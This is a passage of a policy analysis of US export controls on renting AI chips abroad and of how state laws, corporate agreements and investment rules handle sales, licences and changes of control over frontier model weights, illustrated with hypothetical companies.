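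Staying under one test can cause an operator to meet the other. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the rest, so that BIS does not add it all together. But if an operator moved Chinese customers using 700 H100s into a separate 1,000-chip building, they would use less than 12 million TPP there but 70% of the building's capacity. If one customer accounted for most of that, the building would meet the older test.

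### A transfer in which nothing moves

A chip seller cannot know on the day of the sale everything the buyer will later do with the chips. Suppose Fir buys its 4,000 H100s when it has no covered customers and plans to have none. The seller checks this and needs no licence. A year later, Fir rents 400 chips to the first Chinese subsidiary, which leaves it under the threshold. Three months later, it signs the lease with the second.

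The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, but under the rule a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" counts as a transfer (in-country), so Fir needs a licence before the second lease starts. BIS puts the duty on the owner or operator of the data center, or on any other party making the transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that it applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale, so Fir would still need a licence if it had bought the chips second-hand.

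This builds on existing US export law, which already defined an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user. The prohibited use is new, and the duty falls on whoever has custody. California's and New York's laws on frontier models mostly don't regulate hosts, whereas this rule makes the host of the chips responsible because the host knows who is logging in.

A supplier that ships covered hardware without a licence must notify the recipient that anyone who uses or transfers the hardware to rent more than 12 million TPP to covered companies will need to get authorisation. The recipient must also follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers.

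Once Fir crosses the threshold, a supplier who knew about the two leases would, on the rule's wording, need a licence to send it even one more eight-chip server, even if that server were for a Norwegian hospital. This is because the threshold measures what the data center provides, not the size of a shipment.

Data centers that were already renting significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". They must hold the licence by that date, so even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS is slow to decide.

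### Two customers deep

The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller can't avoid the requirement by asking no questions. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller has to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

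Jones Day reports that a licence is also needed when someone uses the rented chips to train or supply models for covered companies. Suppose a chip seller supplies Fir, Fir rents 1,000 H100s to a consultancy, and the consultancy trains a model for a bank in Shanghai. The arrangement may need a licence even though Fir is Norwegian and the consultancy is Swiss.

This is a heavy burden. Fir may not want to give its customer list to a supplier that also sells to its competitors, and the consultancy may have promised the bank confidentiality. A small data center without a compliance department could lose its supply of chips for failing to answer a questionnaire, even if it had no Chinese customers. Suppliers will probably ask for more than the rule requires, since the penalty for missing a covered customer would hurt them much more than losing one sale.

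BIS answers that narrower checks would be easy to evade. The preamble refers to companies that might escape the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Checking only the name on the lease would miss a Chinese group renting through a new subsidiary in Dublin. This is a good answer for ownership, which a data center can ask about and often verify in company registers. It is weaker for the consultancy, because Fir can't normally see whom a model is for, and a false statement from the consultancy may leave no trace on Fir's machines.

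### Recommendation systems and five countries

The rule exempts computing power that a data center provides only for a "commercial recommender system", as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers tools designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. BIS says these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese retailer could therefore rent 2,000 H100s in Norway to recommend shoes to its customers.

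The exception does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The retailer would lose the exception if it added a chatbot that described the shoes, or used the chips for one weekend to fine-tune a language model. The same chips can run both covered and excluded systems, so Fir would have to rely on the retailer's word or monitor what the chips were running.

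BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because it considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. The requirement applies even to a single chip, regardless of what anyone knows about its end use. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions.

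An American cloud company in Malaysia therefore needs no licence under the country rule, but it is not exempt from the rental control. If it provided 800 H100s to covered companies, it would need the same licence as Fir.

Law firms disagree about whether the United Arab Emirates faces a new requirement. BIS's summary names only the five countries, but Holland & Knight reports a new requirement for the UAE as well, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Another part of the rule probably explains the difference. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored older licence requirements for three groups of countries when it removed the AI Diffusion Rule, and the UAE belongs to one of those groups. On that reading, BIS revived an old requirement for the UAE rather than adding a sixth country to the new list.

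### Does BIS have the power?

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, given the agency's earlier advice on rented computing power and its support for the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

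BIS calls the control a "logical extension of existing controls". BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, and it argues that renting the same chips to that company would defeat the purpose of that requirement.

That answer is fairly strong for new sales and for changes of use. The chips are undoubtedly items under export law, they remain so abroad, and BIS has long restricted sales for particular end uses. The licence covers the chips, and the rental is only the reason for requiring it. The government's legal position is therefore stronger here than it was with Claude Fable 5, where it had to treat a foreign user's access to the model as an export in itself.

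The answer is weaker for rentals that began before the rule. If Fir had signed both leases in 2025, nobody would have exported anything or changed the use of any chip since the rule took effect. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" may get around this problem, because BIS can pressure an operator by refusing it new chips without proving that the old leases were unlawful. An operator that expects to replace its hardware every few years would take that threat seriously.

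### Reading the 50% test back into 2023

BIS presents the 50% test as an interpretation of the 2023 control, not as a new requirement. On this view, a company already needed a licence in 2024 to export chips for a data center whose main user was Chinese. BIS says companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deployments "contestable".

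The 2023 text gives BIS's reading some support, since a data center built solely to serve one Chinese company is, in ordinary English, "for" that company. But the regulation's published example is a cloud provider with its headquarters in China and a site elsewhere. That provider would hold the chips itself, so the example does not suggest that a rental customer counts. No reader could have derived a 50% threshold from the text, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions supported the opposite reading.

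In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies outside China, but did not mention a 50% test. It also told bona fide data center operators who were otherwise complying with the regulations that the guidance did not require them to stop using their chips "until further notice". An operator could reasonably have taken this as permission to continue using them.

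The government's strongest case is against operators who were little more than a front for a single tenant. Penalising a company whose Chinese customers happened to use 55% of a busy site would be much harder to justify. BIS may not need to bring many such cases, since the possibility of facing one gives operators a reason to disclose and to apply for licences.

### Chips inside the United States

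The rule covers only foreign data centers. An American cloud company needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to Fir's two Chinese tenants from a site in Norway. It doesn't need one to rent them the same number from Virginia, even though the tenants could do the same work there, because those chips have never been exported.

BIS describes its aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on shipments. That explains why the rule omits rentals in the United States, but does not justify the omission. A defender could add that American authorities can inspect a site in Virginia and order it to stop, and that the rule may draw business towards places where they have that power. But the rule does not require anyone to review a Virginia rental beforehand, even one a hundred times the foreign threshold. This gap exists because an export rule applies only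 when there is an export or a transfer abroad, however it measures computing power.

The rule could also still change. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting mainly on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

### Taking capacity back

A data center needs contracts that allow it to obey the rule. If Fir has promised a tenant 400 H100s for five years and BIS refuses a licence, Fir has to break either the lease or the law. A careful operator would therefore require each tenant to disclose its ultimate parent and report any change, and would reserve the right to suspend service if a licence was refused or expired. It would also want the right to take back part of the capacity. Taking back 43 of the 800 H100s would reduce Fir's total to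 757, which is under the threshold, and leave the tenants with about 95% of their capacity.

A lease could also let the supplier reclaim chips on safety grounds, for example if a tenant's model helped people build weapons. This private trigger would need the same elements as a public one. A clause that applied whenever the supplier considered a model "unsafe" would be quick to use but open to abuse, especially if the supplier sold a competing model. Requiring a court's finding would probably make the clause take effect too late. A workable version might let the supplier suspend service immediately on the basis of a named capability test or a regulator's order, then send the dispute to an independent expert within days, with compensation for the tenant if the supplier was wrong.

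Reclaiming chips works because two customers can't use the same chip at once, but it doesn't affect copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere. If the tenant were running Model M and had kept such a copy, losing 4,000 H100s would end a large service or a training run, but the tenant could run the model again for a few users as soon as it found 60 other H100s.

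## Changes of ownership and corporate control

If Alder sells the rights to Model M, or an investor buys Alder, a new party may decide who uses the model and which safeguards it has, even though the weights stay on Birch's servers. Most laws on frontier models impose duties on whoever trained the model, so the effect of a deal depends heavily on what the buyer buys.

### New York's transfer clause

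Under the first version of New York's RAISE bill, which the State Assembly considered in 2025, the buyer of a frontier model became the "large developer" and took on all the duties if the seller transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights. In any other deal, the duties stayed with the company that had trained the model.

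Model M is below New York's compute threshold, so suppose Alder sells M's successor, which took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and $340 million to train. Cedar, the software group, pays $2 billion for the weights, the training code and the right to resell the model. Alder keeps only the right to continue using the model in its own customer-support chatbot. That right might be worth $50,000 a year, but the clause does not apply because Alder has kept it.

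Alder would then have had duties it could not perform. The bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but Alder would have learned of a theft from Cedar's servers only if Cedar told it. Cedar could have removed the model's filters without breaking the law, because it was not the large developer. A first violation could have cost Alder up to 5% of its training costs, or $17 million. Alder might have asked Cedar to promise to pay any fines. But the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to someone in exchange for the right to use a developer's products, and a court might have applied that rule to the sale.

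Rights a seller had already granted could have caused the same problem. Microsoft, for example, has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune (2025). A developer arguably has no "full" rights to transfer while such an agreement lasts.

The clause made sense as a check on sellers, because it kept Alder from shedding its duties while still profiting from the model. But a buyer could acquire a powerful model without any duties by insisting that the seller keep a token right.

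### What the amended act requires

The 2026 amendments replaced the whole text, and the new version has no clause that passes duties to a buyer. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. A company that only bought a model would seem to be in the same position.

A change of ownership can still require a new disclosure. Under the version of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Assembly, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years, after a material change, or "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred", whichever comes first. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state's online portal is open and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

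This is a weak form of notice. Alder could sell the successor without telling the state, because its annual revenue of $60 million is under the $500 million that makes a developer "large". A large developer would have to renew its statement, but the act requires only its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, not the name of the model's buyer, though the state could add that to the form. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.02% of the price Cedar paid.

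The act also treats buying the company differently from buying the model, even though the buyer ends up in charge of the same weights either way. Suppose Cedar has annual revenue of $2 billion and has never trained a frontier model. If it buys Alder's shares, Alder is still the developer, and the revenue test now includes Cedar's $2 billion because the two companies are affiliates. Alder becomes a large frontier developer and has to publish a safety framework. If Cedar buys only the model, Alder's revenue is still $60 million, Cedar is not a frontier developer, and neither company has the heavier duties.

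A buyer that already trains frontier models is a partial exception, because a large developer's framework has to cover its "frontier models", which could include one it bought.

The exemption for universities may create another gap. Burgher Gray, describing the law as signed in December 2025 with the changes agreed at that time, wrote that universities doing academic research were exempt only if they did not later transfer intellectual property to commercial entities. The amended act exempts them without that condition. A New York university could therefore train a frontier model for research and sell it to a company that has never trained one. The university might lose its exemption for the sale, since selling a model is not research, but the company would still have no duties.

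### "Material" and "substantially all"

OpenAI accepted stricter triggers in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the state's conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. The corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval for "any sale of material assets" and for any "Deemed Liquidation Event". The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control.

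The 21 days do not start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement does not expressly let the state veto a deal, but the attorney general supervises charities and could go to court before the deal closed.

The agreement treats a sale of assets and a change of control as separate events. If OpenAI sold the weights of its best model without changing its board or owners, the nonprofit would have to approve the sale, but the notice clause would not require notice to the attorney general.

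The agreement does not define "material", although assets are measured against the company and its subsidiaries as a whole. Corporate law usually sets a much higher threshold. Under Delaware law, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders must vote before a company sells, leases or exchanges "all or substantially all" of its assets. In Gimbel v. Signal (1974), a Delaware court let a conglomerate sell its oil business without a vote, although the business made up 26% of its assets and 41% of its net worth. In Hollinger v. Hollinger International (2004), the court equated "substantially all" with "essentially everything".

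Suppose Alder is worth $4 billion. The successor accounts for $2 billion of that, Model M for $600 million and a virology version of Model M for $4 million.

| Alder sells | Share of its value | Material? | Substantially all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The successor | 50% | Yes | Probably not |
| Model M | 15% | Probably | No |
| The virology version | 0.1% | No | No |

The virology version could easily be the most dangerous of the three. Both tests measure an asset's value to the company's owners, which is sensible for protecting shareholders but protects other people poorly.

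Weights cause a further difficulty because a company can sell a copy and keep the original. If Alder sells unencrypted copies of the successor to five customers under ordinary licences, five more organisations can run the model. Alder could still plausibly argue that it has disposed of no asset, because it owns everything it owned before.

An exclusive licence is closer to a sale. A frontier model may be out of date in two or three years, so Cedar's five-year exclusive licence gives it nearly all of the model's commercial value while Alder keeps the title. A company with OpenAI's wording could still argue that a licence is not a "sale" of material assets. The National Venture Capital Association's standard charter, which many American start-ups use, addresses this by including an exclusive licence of substantially all the assets in its definition of a deemed liquidation event. OpenAI may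 define the term similarly, but the agreement with California contains no definition.

A long lease of computing power raises the same question. If an AI developer leased its whole training cluster to a rival for five years, and the chips were nearly obsolete by the end, the developer would have given up most of the cluster's value without selling it. Delaware's wording includes leases, so shareholders might have a vote, but only if the cluster was nearly all of the developer's assets. A data center company such as Fir leases out chips every day, and a court would be unlikely to treat that as a disposal of the company.

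### Control without ownership

A company's largest owner may not control it. Fortune reports that Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI's commercial arm, and OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the nonprofit's stake at 26%. Yet the nonprofit alone appoints the directors, through a special class of shares. Microsoft could raise its stake to 60% and still be unable to appoint a director. If the special shares were transferred, control of the company could change with little effect on anyone's financial stake.

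Anthropic separates ownership and control even further. Amazon and Google hold large stakes in the company but have no seats on its board. A trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under that provision, a shareholder vote could cause a change of control without any sale of shares.

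New York's disclosure statement is poorly suited to such a structure because it would probably omit trustees who own no stock. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one must list only those with an interest of 50% or more.

Legal control is also a weak safeguard if nobody exercises it independently. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reported in September that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the corporation's board. Almost the same people would therefore decide whether to propose selling a model and whether to approve the sale. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. However, the chair of its safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and met no resistance. The agreement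 requires a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, which would help a little.

### Governments that review deals

Governments can also review a deal themselves. Meta bought Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, for about $2 billion in December 2025. Manus began in China but had moved to Singapore earlier that year. Beijing blocked the deal on national security grounds in spring 2026, and in August Meta was about to unwind it completely, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus was independent again under its founders by early September.

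China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal. Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase on 29 December. Returning the shares to their former owners does not undo what engineers learned during the more than seven months that Meta owned the company. For a company whose main asset is a set of weights, a review after the sale would probably come too late. China's new registration duty, which covers a change of owner or actual controller, at least applies before the export.

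The US Treasury restricts investment in the other direction, from the United States into China. Its rules, in force since January 2025, generally ban Americans from buying even a small stake in a private Chinese company that is developing an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Above 10²³, the investor must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. If Alder were Chinese, Americans generally could not invest in it, because Model M was trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

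The Treasury's investment rules can be stricter about a partial purchase than a complete one. They exempt an American who buys out all the Chinese owners, provided the company no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. Under New York's original clause, by contrast, only a complete transfer moved the duties. The rules differ because the Treasury is worried about American money and expertise helping a company that remains Chinese, whereas New York needed to know who was responsible for a model. In December 2025 Congress wrote the investment programme into law and ordered revised rules, so the details may change.

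The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own ownership test, which is currently suspended. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive some or all American goods and technology. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 would automatically apply the same restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations (Federal Register, 2025). BIS suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, and on that day extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports. The rule's return may therefore depend more on trade talks than on the risks of any export.

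The test adds up the stakes of listed owners, so holdings of 30% and 20% together meet it. It also applies through chains of companies. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, which owns half of a fourth, the rule covers the fourth, although the listed company's indirect share is only 12.5%. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* notes that the test depends on ownership, not control. A listed company that owned 49% of a business and appointed its whole board would therefore not bring that business under the rule.

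| Rule | Ownership event | Is control without ownership enough? | Threshold for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's disclosure duty | Transfer of the model, or a material change in the listed owners | Not clearly | 10²⁶ operations |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The nonprofit plans to consent to a change of control | Probably | None |
| US outbound investment rules | An American takes a stake in a Chinese developer | Sometimes, as with a loan that carries board seats | 10²³ for notice, 10²⁵ for a ban |
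| BIS Affiliates Rule (suspended) | Listed organisations own at least 50% | No | None |
| China's interim registration duty | A foreign entity becomes owner or actual controller | Yes | For large models, 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a leading level of capability |

### Should a new controller have duties?

All these rules treat some change in ownership or control as a reason for scrutiny, but only New York's repealed clause transferred safety duties to the new owner. There is a good case for transferring them, because otherwise a company can avoid a law's safety duties by selling its model. Under the amended RAISE Act, a large developer must follow its own published safety framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If Cedar has never trained a frontier model, it has no framework to violate. A company's voluntary commitments may also end with a sale.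 OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of OpenAI's models, but it would have no authority over a model that another company had bought outright.

A new controller may also care less about safety. Cedar would want to earn back its $2 billion, and removing the safeguards would cost it very little. Outright sales of frontier models are rare, so there is little evidence about how buyers behave. Existing owners can also loosen safeguards without a sale. Not For Private Gain argues that the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California and EU rules is weaker than its older Preparedness Framework. A transfer trigger can't prevent such changes, but it can stop a model from falling outside the rules altogether when it is sold.

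Opponents of transfer triggers object to the burden on companies. Under the Affiliates Rule, exporters would have to investigate the ownership of a great many foreign customers to find the few that needed a licence. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would spare exporters 245 licence applications at about half an hour each, or 121 hours in total, but this estimate omits most of the work of investigating ownership. An approval process could do more harm to a start-up. If Alder had enough cash for three months and a regulator took six months to approve a new investor, Alder would fail while it waited.

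A trigger that covered every transfer of weights would hinder hosting and outside testing. An evaluator with a month to test a model before release can't wait two months for permission to receive it. Developers would then do more of their testing themselves, and the public would have less reason to trust the results.

A broad trigger would also favour large companies. Alder rents servers from Birch, licenses its model to Cedar, sends a copy to an evaluator and raises money from investors. A large company that does all of this inside one corporate group might never trigger the rule, while Alder would trigger it four times. Alder's simplest way to avoid the rule might be to sell itself to such a company. A safety rule that encouraged such sales would concentrate powerful models and chips in fewer companies.

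These are good objections to a broad trigger but much weaker ones to a narrow trigger. An evaluator, a minority investor and Birch normally have no right to decide who may use the model, change its safeguards or pass on its weights. A rule could apply only when someone new gains at least one of those powers over the model as a whole. Cedar would meet that test under its exclusive licence, while Birch would not, although it would still need duties to protect its copy.

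The test would also have to ignore minor rights that a seller keeps. American merger rules for the drug industry have done this since 2013. They count an exclusive patent licence as an asset purchase if it transfers "all commercially significant rights", even if the patent holder keeps limited manufacturing rights. Under a similar rule for AI, Alder's chatbot would make no difference. The merger rules are about competition, so a safety rule would have to list the rights that matter for safety, such as the right to retrain the model.

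### Four designs and three deals

Lawmakers could attach at least four kinds of duty to a transfer. They could require notice, require advance approval, pass the existing duties to the new controller, or make both parties responsible. The next table applies each design to three ways Cedar might acquire the successor. It assumes a simple rule that covers only transfers of ownership and judges each deal separately.

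| Design | Full sale | Five-year exclusive licence | Series of small transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | The regulator learns of the sale; Cedar gets no safety duties | No notice | No notice |
| Prior approval | The regulator can refuse or set conditions | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| Duties pass with the asset | Cedar takes over; Alder is released | Alder keeps the duties but not the control | Alder keeps the duties |
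| Joint duties | Alder and Cedar are both responsible | Only Alder is responsible | Only Alder is responsible |

If the trigger were based on control, the exclusive licence would be treated much like the full sale, and the design of the trigger would matter more than the form of the contract.

A notice requirement places little burden on the parties, and it suits share purchases in which the developer keeps its duties and its staff. The timing of the notice matters more than its form. Notice 21 days before closing gives a regulator time to ask questions or go to court, whereas notice after closing may arrive when Cedar already has the file. Notice alone does not fix the main problem, which is that Cedar may have no duties even if the regulator knows it has bought a dangerous model.

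Prior approval is the only one of the four designs that can stop a dangerous transfer before it happens, but it costs the most and needs a standard for refusing deals. If a regulator could reject a buyer merely for being "unsuitable", investors would struggle to predict its decisions and politicians might try to influence them. Approval therefore seems best reserved for models above a high capability threshold, with a short deadline after which the deal can go ahead. The regulator could ask whether the buyer can meet the seller's security standard and has agreed to keep the necessary safeguards.

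Passing the duties to the buyer puts them on the party that can carry them out, but a seller could escape them by choosing a weak buyer. If Alder sold the successor to a new company with $10,000 in the bank, large fines would not deter that company, because it could not pay them. The first RAISE text made affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability and had made penalties harder to recover. That would help only if the new company were affiliated with Alder. Alder should keep its duties until the buyer has published a safety framework and shown that it can follow it.

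Under joint duties, neither party can use the contract to escape responsibility, but each may rely on the other to do the work. Alder would also charge Cedar for the risk of failures Alder could not prevent. A fairer version would divide the duties. Alder would have to hand over its test results, known jailbreaks and incident history, and answer for anything it concealed. Cedar would have to secure the weights, control access and report incidents. If Alder could still take back the model or veto changes to its safeguards, it would share responsibility for those decisions.

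For a full sale, it is probably best to pass the duties to Cedar and make Alder responsible for the handover. Divided duties suit the licence better, because Alder keeps some rights during the five years and gets the model back at the end. When the licence ends, Cedar should have to show that it has deleted its copies, although nobody else can fully verify that.

### Adding up linked transfers

A series of small transfers defeats all four designs if the rule judges each deal separately. Suppose the trigger is a transfer of at least 25% of the model's value, or $500 million for the successor. Alder and Cedar sign six contracts, four months apart, each worth $300 million, or 15% of the value:

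- In month 0, Cedar gets a copy of the weights for its own internal use.
- In month 4, it gets the right to fine-tune the model.
- In month 8, it gets the right to sell access in Europe.
- In month 12, it gets the same right everywhere else.
- In month 16, it gets the training code.
- In month 20, Alder promises not to license the model to anyone else.

Cedar now has 90% of the value and nearly everything a full sale would have given it, but no single contract reached 25%. If the rule added up transfers over 12 months, the contract in month 4 would bring the total to $600 million and meet the trigger. The regulator would receive notice of that contract or have a chance to refuse it. Under the other two designs, Cedar's duties would begin in month 4 rather than never.

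The companies could avoid a 12-month window by waiting 13 months between contracts, but the series would then take more than five years, and the successor would have lost most of its commercial value by the end. A dangerous ability may outlast that value, so a safety rule should count everything Cedar has received and still holds, regardless of when it was received.

Lawmakers also have to decide which transfers count as linked. The venture capital charter refers to a "series of related transactions", so parties could dispute whether Alder and Cedar planned the six contracts together. The Affiliates Rule avoids that question by adding the stakes of all listed owners, even if they have no contact with each other. An automatic total is easier to enforce but can unexpectedly catch people who planned nothing together. For transfers to the same company or its affiliates, an automatic total seems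 fair, since that company knows what it has received. For separate companies, the regulator should have to show that they were acting together.

Adding up the transfers' values would still catch this series too late, because Cedar received the weights in month 0. The regulator could refuse the contract in month 4, but Cedar would already have the file and could fine-tune it in breach of its licence. The rule should therefore have a separate trigger for handing over a complete copy that the recipient can run and change without the owner's key, even if the licence forbids changes. Evaluators that work on sealed hardware would not set it off, and those that need an unsealed copy could be exempt if they accept security duties.

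The recipient should have to keep the count, because it may be the only party that knows everything it has acquired. For example, Cedar might get a compressed copy from one of Alder's customers, an adapter from Elm and the right to fine-tune from Alder, without any of the three sellers knowing about the others.
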